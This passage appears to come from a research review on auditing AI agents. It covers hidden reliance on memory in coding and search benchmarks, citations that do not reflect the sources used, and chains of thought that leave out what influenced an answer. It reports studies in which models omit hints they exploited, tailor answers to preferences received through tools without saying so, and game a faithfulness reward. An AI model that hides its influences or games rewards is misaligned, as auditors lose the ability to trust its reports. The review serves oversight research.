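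Most of the drop in success came from changing the names, which on its own lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the report made no difference to two models and lowered DeepSeek's success by 2 points. The agents also took more actions. In the two models whose actions the researchers break down, 82 to 84% of the extra actions were exploration (listing folders, searching, reading files and running small experiments), and the rest were editing and testing.

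The names mattered less when agents only had to answer questions about a project. On 144 such questions, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek scored about the same but took 43% more actions.

### Lost memory or harder reading?

The agent may instead have scored lower because the transformed projects are harder to search, in which case we can't infer anything about memory from the scores. Good names help anyone who reads code, and a developer who had never seen Django would also struggle more if "QuerySet" became "LedgerSuite". *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, which compares how people and models read deliberately obscured code, cites research showing that poor names increase human readers' mental load.

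Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found evidence for both explanations. When they replaced the names in a set of realistic programs, GPT-4o's score for summarising the purpose of each class fell from 87.3 to 58.7, as expected if names carry meaning. But models also got worse at predicting a program's output, from 85.4% to 71.2% on competition problems, even though names don't affect what a program computes. Le and colleagues suggest that names act as cues for retrieving memorised code. However, a reader who has memorised nothing can also lose track of badly named variables, so the second result doesn't show which explanation is right either.

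Some of Chen and colleagues' design choices make the rival explanation less likely. The harness translated the problem report along with the code, so an agent could still take a name from the report and search for it. The new names were also readable words in the usual format rather than random strings.

The main evidence that unfamiliar names did not simply make tasks harder is a control experiment on 110 problems reported after GPT-5.4-mini's release, so the model could not have memorised them or their fixes. If the names had made tasks harder, the transformations should have lowered the success rate here too, but it stayed at 17.27%.

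That result is weaker than it sounds, because 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. If the model's score had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and random variation could easily mask a drop that small. The researchers also ran this control on only one of their four models.

The number of actions is more informative. The same transformations increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer problems. If strange names were the only difficulty, the increases should have been similar.

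However, the two sets differ in more than age. The newer problems were much harder for the model to begin with, and strange names may not make an agent search much longer if it is going to fail anyway. *MemoReason* (2026) raises this objection to studies that compare familiar and unfamiliar material using different tasks, since the tasks themselves may explain the gap. A stronger control would use old and new problems that human developers find equally hard.

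Chen and colleagues also report that, among the newer problems, the extra cost was greater in older, widely used projects. The model could have known these projects even though it could not have memorised the problems, so familiarity with a project probably accounts for some of the effect on SWE-bench Verified, alongside memory of particular fixes. The experiment supports the claim that parametric memory helps these agents, but doesn't establish how much of the 6 to 14 points this memory explains.

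The rival explanation, that the search is easy, cannot account for success on the recall tests. In those tests, the model names the faulty file from a problem report and has no project to search.

### Recall that looks like search

Memory can therefore affect which file an agent opens. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bug in Django caused the framework to overwrite a user's method. With the original names, the agent listed the project's contents, searched for the method's name in the folder for database models, opened the right file near the right lines and saw the problem. It took 37 actions in all. With the transformed names, it went through the folders, tests and configuration files and built a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same fix but took 217 actions.

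The same model produced both traces while working on the same bug, although the shorter one looks like the work of a better investigator. The agent got the method's name from the problem report and may have chosen the folder because it knew Django. It may instead have worked out where to look from the folder names or remembered this bug, and the trace doesn't show which.

Short traces like this are common. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the files that agents opened in the SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agents solved. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of its solved tasks, and three or fewer in 88.0%. A model that knows a project can fix one file using what it remembers about the others, so an auditor who concluded that the unopened files were irrelevant could be mistaken. The fix will be wrong if one of those files has since changed. The accounts agent could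 make the same mistake with a standard contract if it opened only the page with the prices and assumed that the payment terms were the usual ones.

This also makes good results on public projects weaker evidence of how an agent will perform on private ones. An agent that goes straight to the right file in Django may need to search much more in a company's own code, which no model has seen in training.

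### Search agents that already know the answer

Web search agents raise the same problem. *BrowseComp* is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, so when an agent answers correctly after many searches, the searches appear to have produced the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by removing the tools. With four attempts per question and no search, the share of BrowseComp questions that models answered correctly at least once ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

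These figures show that the answer was often available from memory, but not that an agent used its memory when it could also search. To test this, the researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it appeared in the model's own reasoning before any search result, and the share passed 60% late in the runs. Some of this information may have been inferred from the question or earlier pages, not remembered. Still, the agents were often checking a guess rather than following up something they had found. The trace of such a run would show a search, a page that contains the answer and then the answer, just as if the page had supplied it.

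The pages still affected the agents' answers. In another experiment, the agents searched a fixed collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answer. The average score across six models fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with this search, though agents that were only reciting from memory should have done about equally well in both cases. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were not, and these may have led the agents away from answers they would otherwise have given. It seems that the agents often recalled an answer from memory, then kept or dropped it depending on the search results. In that case, both memory and the search results influenced the final answer, but the trace records only the search results.

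The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. This time the researchers checked whether the new questions were simply harder. People who could use only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. The drop is therefore better evidence of reliance on memory than the coding control, although questions that are equally hard for people could still differ in difficulty for a model for reasons other than memory.

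The agents also finished many BrowseComp questions after only a few searches, and these short runs mostly disappeared on the new questions. A very short run on a hard question is therefore a reason to suspect that the agent already had an answer in mind, though its first search may have been lucky.

Models vary widely in how much they can answer from memory. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model gave exactly correct answers to 36.65% of 3,869 search questions without retrieving anything, while Qwen3-32B did so for 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen to write the final answers in their experiments, so that correct answers would depend more on what the search agent found. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Qwen could still answer nearly one question in five from memory.

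How many questions a model answers correctly from memory can also depend on whether the experimenter pushes it to guess. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model that could reply "I don't know" gave no correct answers from memory on any benchmark. When the researchers pushed it to guess, it still got almost nothing right on two benchmarks, one of them a version of BrowseComp, but on a third, KILT, its guesses recovered most of the correct answers that the full system produced with retrieval. Asking a model whether it can answer from memory is therefore a poor way to find out, and the result for one model and one set of questions may not hold for another.

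An agent may also rely on memory and open nothing. *The Library Theorem* (2026) describes agents that had to look up entries through an index. In one condition with familiar encyclopedia material, the agent never read a page of content in most runs, and accuracy was 27%. With numbers that the model could not have known, the same kind of agent scored 100%. In this case the trace does offer a clue, because if the agent answered without reading any pages, the answer must have come from somewhere else.

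### Other inputs without an opening call

Some inputs that the agent never opened are easier to study than parametric memory, because they reach the model as text. For example, if the harness inserted the company's signature rule and the log recorded it, an experimenter could change the rule and replay the decision.

Notes saved from earlier runs can have a large effect. The software tasks in *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) depend on facts from earlier sessions that an agent could not work out from the current one. Agents with no memory of those sessions passed 21 of 180 tests (12%), while agents with memory passed 46% to 54%, depending on which of three memory systems they used. If the harness had added the notes without logging them, an auditor with only the last session's trace would not see the deciding fact.

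A stored note can also keep affecting a run after the step that needed it. *REM* (2026) proposes rules for when coding agents should store, recall and discard past experience. It warns that a recalled solution left in the context biases every later turn towards what worked in another run. The note may therefore change a step far from the one that retrieved it.

Several notes together can teach an agent a rule that nobody wrote down. Suppose the accounts agent has saved notes on ten correct invoices, all from the same furniture supplier. It might learn to approve invoices that match their contracts, or to approve invoices from that supplier. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes a way to tell these rules apart by changing one factor at a time. The experimenter would send the agent an invoice from the same supplier with the wrong price, then one from a different supplier with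 the right price. An agent that approves the first and holds the second has learned the wrong rule, even though each of its notes is accurate.

The task may contain the answer. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found problem reports in the original SWE-bench that spelled out the solution. One, from the mathematics library SymPy, included the exact code needed for the fix. An agent could copy that code and open the relevant file just to see where to paste it.

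File names are a subtler cue, because an agent that lists a folder learns something about every file in it without opening any of them. One change in *RepoMirage* renamed the file that needed fixing and placed convincing fakes nearby. Others hid the links between files and moved fixed values out of the code into separate files. The programs behaved as before, but with all the changes together, average success across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Each change also lowered success on its own. Li and colleagues made the search harder on purpose, so these figures cannot measure memory, but they suggest that agents had been relying on names and other surface cues to decide what to open. In the original runs, a file that the agent passed over because of its name would appear in the trace only as a line in a folder listing.

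## Whether cited sources are the sources that were used

When an accounts agent approves an invoice and cites the contract, a reader will usually take the contract as the basis for the approval. That is right only if the contract exists, the agent opened it, it supports the agent's claim, and the agent used it to make the claim. A citation can have each of these properties without the next:

| Property | How to check it | Example where it holds but the next does not |
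|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look it up | The agent cites a real contract that it never opened. |
| The agent opened it | Read the trace | The agent opens the contract, then cites it for the claim that all 40 chairs have arrived. |
| It supports the claim | Compare the source with the claim | The agent correctly cites the contract for the $230 price, but would have approved any price. |
| The agent used it for the claim | Change the source and run the agent again | None: the citation is faithful. |

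Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguished between a source that supports a claim and a source the model used to make it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) They call a citation "faithful" only if the model used the source, but other researchers use the word more loosely. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), a faithfulness failure is a citation whose source does not contain the claim, so a good faithfulness score there is not evidence that the model used the sources it cited.

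In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or post-rationalized, meaning that it answered from memory and then looked for a document to cite. A model that post-rationalizes carelessly might instead cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", which a reader could catch.

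Some systems post-rationalize by design, writing the whole answer first and then searching for documents to attach to it. Their citations cannot reflect how the model arrived at the answer, and no experiment is needed to show this. It is harder to tell whether citations are faithful when a model writes the answer and its citations together.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Invented sources are the easiest failure to catch. In *MagTrace* (2026), models reported the magnetic order of materials and cited papers as evidence. A model without search usually gave only the papers' titles. For 25% of the magnetic orders with a checkable citation, none of the titles it gave led to a paper in the literature databases.

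When the model without search cited a real paper that had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of 122 citations (17%), compared with 5% for a model that ran a single search and 7% for a full search agent. Checking only that the papers exist would not have caught these errors. The model without search also cited some papers that supported its claims, even though it had opened none of them, so a citation that supports a claim doesn't prove that the agent opened the source.

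Web research reports also often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations of 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic. But among these 11, the share of citations that supported the specific claim ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

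The method may account for some of these failures. The software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge, another language model, also counted claims it was unsure about as unsupported. Another evaluation, cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*, found support for 78% of the citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search.

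Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. The cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when the limit was 2 calls and 17% when it was 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. At every limit, over 92% of links worked and were relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, though agents that search longer may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Whatever the cause, a trace with many searches doesn't guarantee that the cited pages support the agent's claims.

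When several agents share the work, the one that writes the citation may never have seen the source. In Nvidia's research system AI-Q, "searcher" agents condense web pages, "researcher" agents write notes from the results, and an "orchestrator" writes the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's sentences with the input that agent had received. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the input did not support it or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

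The searchers made such mistakes in only 3.8% of the snippets they copied from single pages, but the researchers made them in 70.8% of their sentences. Many of these mistakes never reached the final report. Of the errors that did appear in final reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that nothing in its input supported, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as using a note without carrying over its source. An automated judge assigned these labels, which matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

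An auditor needs to know which agent opened a page and what that agent passed on, so a log showing only that "the system" opened it is not enough. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator raw snippets instead of notes and told it not to use uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

### Citing pages without opening them

Research agents often cite pages that they have not opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, ran seven systems on four sets of research questions and counted the cited links that each system opened. They also scored how far the reports' main conclusions overstated the evidence. The first and last columns of figures are for ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions:

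| System | Cited links opened | Range across the four sets | Overstated conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.7% | 16.1–30.0% | 27.4% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 19.2% | 8.9–19.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 1.1–3.5% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% | 0.2–2.3% | 51.5% |
| QUEST | 73.8% | 29.4–73.8% | 55.2% |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini Deep Research | unknown | unknown | 93.4% |

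Figures on opened links are available for four commercial systems, which opened between 0.2% and 30% of the pages they cited. Luna opened none of the pages it cited in 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents. Gemini Deep Research returns a report with links but no record of its browsing.

The models may still have read parts of the unopened pages in their search results. Luna worked mostly from snippets, whose median length was 585 characters, which may be enough to support a simple fact. The Claude models may have received much more text, but because of Anthropic's encryption, Singha Roy and colleagues could count only the pages the models fetched in full, so the figures for the Claude and OpenAI models are not quite comparable.

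An agent may also open a page without reading all of it. When QUEST visits a page, a separate model reads it and returns an extract chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal. QUEST never receives the rest, which may include results that count against its conclusion.

OpenAI's tool logs some page openings as actions, but it also opens pages during other calls without logging them this way. Singha Roy and colleagues found those openings from markers in the returned text. Counting only the logged actions would have missed about three quarters of all openings.

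The last column of the table measures what Singha Roy and colleagues call smoothing, in which an agent combines mixed or limited evidence into a conclusion stronger than the evidence allows. This can happen even when each citation supports part of the conclusion. One model searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. GPT-5 then scores the conclusion from 1 (a fair summary) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table counts scores of 3 or more, which mean that the conclusion lacks an important qualification.

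These scores are rough. In a human check, one annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored at 3 or more. The comparison between systems is weak evidence that opening pages prevents overstatement. The two OpenAI systems opened more pages than the Claude models and overstated less, but QUEST opened the most and overstated about as much as the Claude models.

An experiment gives better evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again with the full text of the documents they had cited. In some runs they also told the models to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements and avoid conclusive language. The share of overstated conclusions changed as follows:

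| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, as before | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Luna improved little with either the instructions or the documents alone, and Sonnet 5 improved more with the instructions than with the documents. Combining the two produced the largest improvement, probably because a model can report a study's limitations only if it has the text that states them and a reason to mention them.

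For one question, Luna compared two papers on training reasoning models, LIMO and s1. Working from web search, it concluded that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance". When it had the full papers, it added that the two used different evaluation methods, so their scores did not show which was better. Both answers cite real, relevant papers, so checking the links would not distinguish the two answers.

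### The planted-text test

None of these checks establishes that a model used the source it cited. To test this, Wallat and colleagues started from a consequence of faithful citation: adding irrelevant text to the documents should not change which one the model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations, and questions that people had typed into a search engine. The test has four steps:

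1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites its sources.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the question again.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document.

The model repeated the phrase in 63 to 70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered document 12% of the time when the researchers had picked that document at random, 57% when the document was relevant but uncited in the original answer, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalization is common.

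Their test had no control, so it could not show how often the model would have cited those documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one. They ran the model with and without the planted words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

They tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They planted the four-word sequence with the most letters from each sentence.

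In one case, researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and supported the claim.

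The table shows how often the model cited the altered passage, as a share of cases. The left columns cover passages the original answer had not cited, and the right columns cover passages it had cited for a different sentence.

| Dataset | Uncited: planted | Uncited: control | Difference | Cited elsewhere: planted | Cited elsewhere: control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
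| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 0% | +9.1 | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 0% | +14.8 | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 0% | +2.9 | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 |

The control for uncited passages is zero by construction. Removing the four planted words restores the original input, and the model gives its original answer because it always picked its most likely next word. Khan and Bhuyan chose a passage that this answer did not cite for the claim, so the planted words account for the whole effect.

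For passages cited elsewhere, the planted rates of 79 to 90% are high because of how the researchers selected the passages. The original answer already cited every one of them, so the control rate is 100%, and planting words could only lower it or leave it unchanged. A fairer count includes only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words. By that count, planting moved the citation in 10.6% to 19.7% of cases, although only RAGTruth, at 10.6%, had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

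Wallat and colleagues' 55% came from passages the model had already cited, so the same selection effect may have inflated it. Their 57% for uncited passages does not have this problem but is about four times Khan and Bhuyan's 14.0% on the same set of questions. The two studies used different models and planted different phrases, so neither figure is a general rate of post-rationalization. Even within one model, the rate was much lower on web text (RAGTruth) than on the three Wikipedia datasets.

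Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training for correct answers makes citations more faithful. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that matched a reference. On Natural Questions the agents' rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original model. In 11 of 12 comparisons across the datasets, the difference could have been due to chance. The exception was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the original model, at 5.9% against 2.9%.

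One would expect this if the reward never depends on the citation, because citing the wrong passage then doesn't lower the agent's reward. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search for their own. Agents might cite differently when they choose what to read.

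### What a moved citation proves

If a model switches its citation to a passage where matching words were planted, this shows that matching text can affect which passage it cites. It does not prove that the model had ignored its original source. In the Heath Ledger case, the model may have taken the actor's name from passage 1 both times and only attached the wrong citation number the second time. Because its answer never changed, the test does not show where the answer came from.

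Khan and Bhuyan raise a related objection themselves. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and passage 4 did contain the words of the claim once they were planted there, so citing it could count as following the instruction. They did not check the flagged cases by hand to see how often this interpretation applies.

The result still matters to someone who relies on citations, because it shows that a few copied words can change which document a model cites. If a supplier's email repeats a phrase from the contract, an accounts agent might cite the email for a price it found in the contract. But the test only measures how easily a citation changes, and an unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model used the cited document either. A model that answers from memory and always cites the best-matching document would pass whenever the planted text was a poor match.

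Proving that a model did not use a source requires a contradiction test. In the Heath Ledger case, the test would replace Ledger's name with another actor's in passage 1 and in any other passage that names him. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, the citation would not be faithful. Wallat and colleagues list a similar requirement among their conditions for faithful citation but did not test it.

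Abbas and colleagues used the edited dates and other values described earlier to measure how often models relied on memory. The smallest model they tested did so for 1.2% of claims, and Llama-3.1-8B for 15.7%. Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with size, reaching 13.3% in the largest model. It was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model Khan and Bhuyan tested.

The models cited sources for these remembered claims about as often as for claims they took from the passages, so a citation was almost no help in telling the two apart. Qwen2.5-7B attached a citation to all 35 of its remembered claims and to 96% of its claims from the passages. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 94% and 98%, respectively.

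These rates may overstate how often models rely on memory. A model that would have used the unedited passage may fall back on memory because the edited value looks wrong. That would explain why less plausible edits raised the rates. Still, most answers followed the edited passages, which is good evidence that these models usually use the passages they receive when those conflict with their memory.

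Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect remembered claims with software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, the usual way to check citations. The software did no better than chance. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC was 0.53, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.65, and it gave the remembered claims slightly higher support scores on average.

They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That works well for ordinary documents. If a contract lists $230 and the model would produce $230 from memory or by guessing, comparing the two can't show where the figure came from. But none of the edited passages contained the remembered value, so a careful reader could have spotted every mismatch. In this experiment, the software must also have been poor at detecting wrong dates. Better software might fix that, but there is no mismatch to detect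 when the source and the model's memory agree.

Removing sources instead of changing them can suggest which ones to examine. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove one document at a time and measure how much the answer and its citations change. They then sort the documents into four groups:

| | Removing it changes the output | Removing it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | "Hallucinated citation" |
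| Not cited | Influential but uncited | Low influence |

In one worked example, a model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One of the documents it cited had only a weak influence on its output, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the output noticeably.

The method makes this failure of citation look more serious than it is. The score depends largely on how many words of the answer change, so a harmless rewording counts as influence. Faizan and Alharthi also set the threshold for each question near the middle of its scores, so about half the documents always qualify as influential. The harness allowed only two citations for ten documents, so some influential documents had to go uncited.

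The label "hallucinated citation" is also too strong, because more than one source may have been enough to produce the answer. Faizan and Alharthi similarly say of their score that an unchanged answer does not prove the removed document had no effect, because the model may have become less sure of the same words.

### How a model decides to cite

If models cite by matching words, there should be signs of it inside the network. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for these signs in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it one document, which stated either that Kampala is the capital of Uganda or an unrelated fact. They told the model to cite the document only if it contained relevant information, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

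They then copied parts of the network's internal state from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. After the answer, the model either opens a citation bracket or ends the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured how strongly it preferred the bracket and scored each copied part by

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant).

Here "relevant" and "irrelevant" are the preferences in the two original runs, and "patched" is the preference after copying part of the relevant run into the irrelevant one. A score of 0 means the copied part made no difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the tendency to cite.

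The decision to cite built up in stages. An early layer processed the word "Uganda" in the document, and the network carried the result to the same word in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the internal state at that word from one run to the other could restore or break the citation. The network had apparently marked "Uganda" as a name that also appeared in the document. Attention heads and other components in the middle layers then contributed to the decision. Disrupting one of these heads removed over 60% of the tendency to cite, although no single head could restore it. Late layers then made the model favor the citation bracket.

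The model's internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation, as it should have been if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model decides whether to cite largely by matching names in the question and the document, possibly in parallel with answering. A model that works this way could cite a document it never used for the answer, because the question and the document both mention Uganda.

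They could also change how often the model cited by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the accuracy of the answers. Weakening a stricter set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. These results fit the idea that citing and answering are partly separate. But when they strengthened the same components on harder questions that required several documents, the share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, so the two processes are probably not fully independent.

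The experiments cover one small model and trace how it produces a citation, but not how it produces the answer. Parallel processing remains a plausible explanation for post-rationalization until researchers trace both in the same model. Name matching could also have contributed to the Heath Ledger case, because the cartoon summary mentioned the Joker and Batman, but that case involved a different model.

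## Whether the agent's stated reasons fill the gap

Many agents also write out their reasoning between actions, and this text seems to explain much more than a citation, which only names a source. Before it approves the invoice, the accounts agent might write, "The contract price is $230 and so is the invoice price, so I can approve this." Researchers call such text a chain of thought. Developers train many current models, known as reasoning models, to write at length before they act or answer.

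Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its action. This depends on whether the text mentions the inputs that mattered and whether writing it affected the action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between two routes from the prompt to the answer, one that passes through the reasoning and one that bypasses it. It also notes that a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out prompt information that mattered. For example, an accounts agent might have to write out a long calculation to check an invoice total, but never mention that the office manager's request made it less strict about a missing delivery note.

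### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test whether a model mentions what influenced it by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete account of the decision would include the hint.

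Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation was not a sign of a complete one. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

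Young gave similar hints to 12 open models on 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the Anthropic figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second scoring method raised the overall rate on the same cases from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%.

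The kind of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a single figure for how much a chain of thought leaves out.

Models disclosed the hints much less often in their final answers than in their chains of thought. A rough keyword search found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. There was a similar gap between reasoning and messages in the agents that doubted a corrupted tool result but passed it on without a warning. An auditor who can read only an agent's messages, or a summary of its reasoning, may miss an influence that the model wrote down in its full reasoning.

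*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a model can mention a hint that did not influence it. The objection is fair if "faithful" means that the text helped to produce the answer, because a hint might affect which arguments a model writes down and then follows. But reasoning that omits the hint still doesn't give an auditor a complete list of the inputs that mattered.

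These tests put the hint in the question, whereas agents get much of their information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether the source of the hint makes a difference. They asked 15 open models, most of them from 2026 and the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also revealed a user preference, such as being liberal or conservative. The same text revealing it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some versions stated the preference outright, and others left the model to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

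The researchers then checked how often the reasoning behind answers that followed the preference included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For every model, this was less common when the preference came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. It was also less common for every model when the model had to infer the preference. Among all cases with a preference, the share of answers that followed it without an explicit decision in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with the tool.

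Asking the models for better explanations did not reliably fix the problem. When the system prompt told them to attribute relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap between tool and user message narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less forthcoming about the user's message.

The experiment is limited because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it, and because an answer can match a preference by coincidence. To reduce coincidental matches, they counted only cases where the same model took no firm position without the preference. In the invoice case, the office manager's request reaches the agent through a tool, so, given this result, the agent may be less likely to mention it than if the manager had typed it into the chat.

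### Search agents whose reasoning does not match their evidence

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, compared the written reasoning of search agents with what came before and after it. They checked whether each search followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search drew on the results, and whether the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the first two, and a text match tested the third. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, three of the agents scored as follows:

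| Agent | Correct answers | Search follows from reasoning | Reasoning draws on results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The agents were about equally accurate, but DeSA's reasoning matched its evidence far less often. As with citations, rewarding only correct answers does not encourage an agent to discuss its search results.

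Zhou and colleagues then retrained Search-R1 with their VERITAS method, which adds small rewards for matching reasoning. When they rewarded the agent for drawing on the search results, its average score for doing so across seven sets of questions rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and its accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. When they applied this reward from the start of training, the score reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They suspect the agent had learned to earn the reward without searching better.

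All these scores compare one piece of text with another, so an agent can pass by summarising a page and then answering from memory. An agent that reads a page and moves straight to its next search fails, even if the page determined what it searched for. To find out whether the reasoning affects the answer, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the action

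In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of a GPT-4o-based agent's reasoning, let the agent continue from there, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the new answer with the original. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming and still reached almost the same answer.

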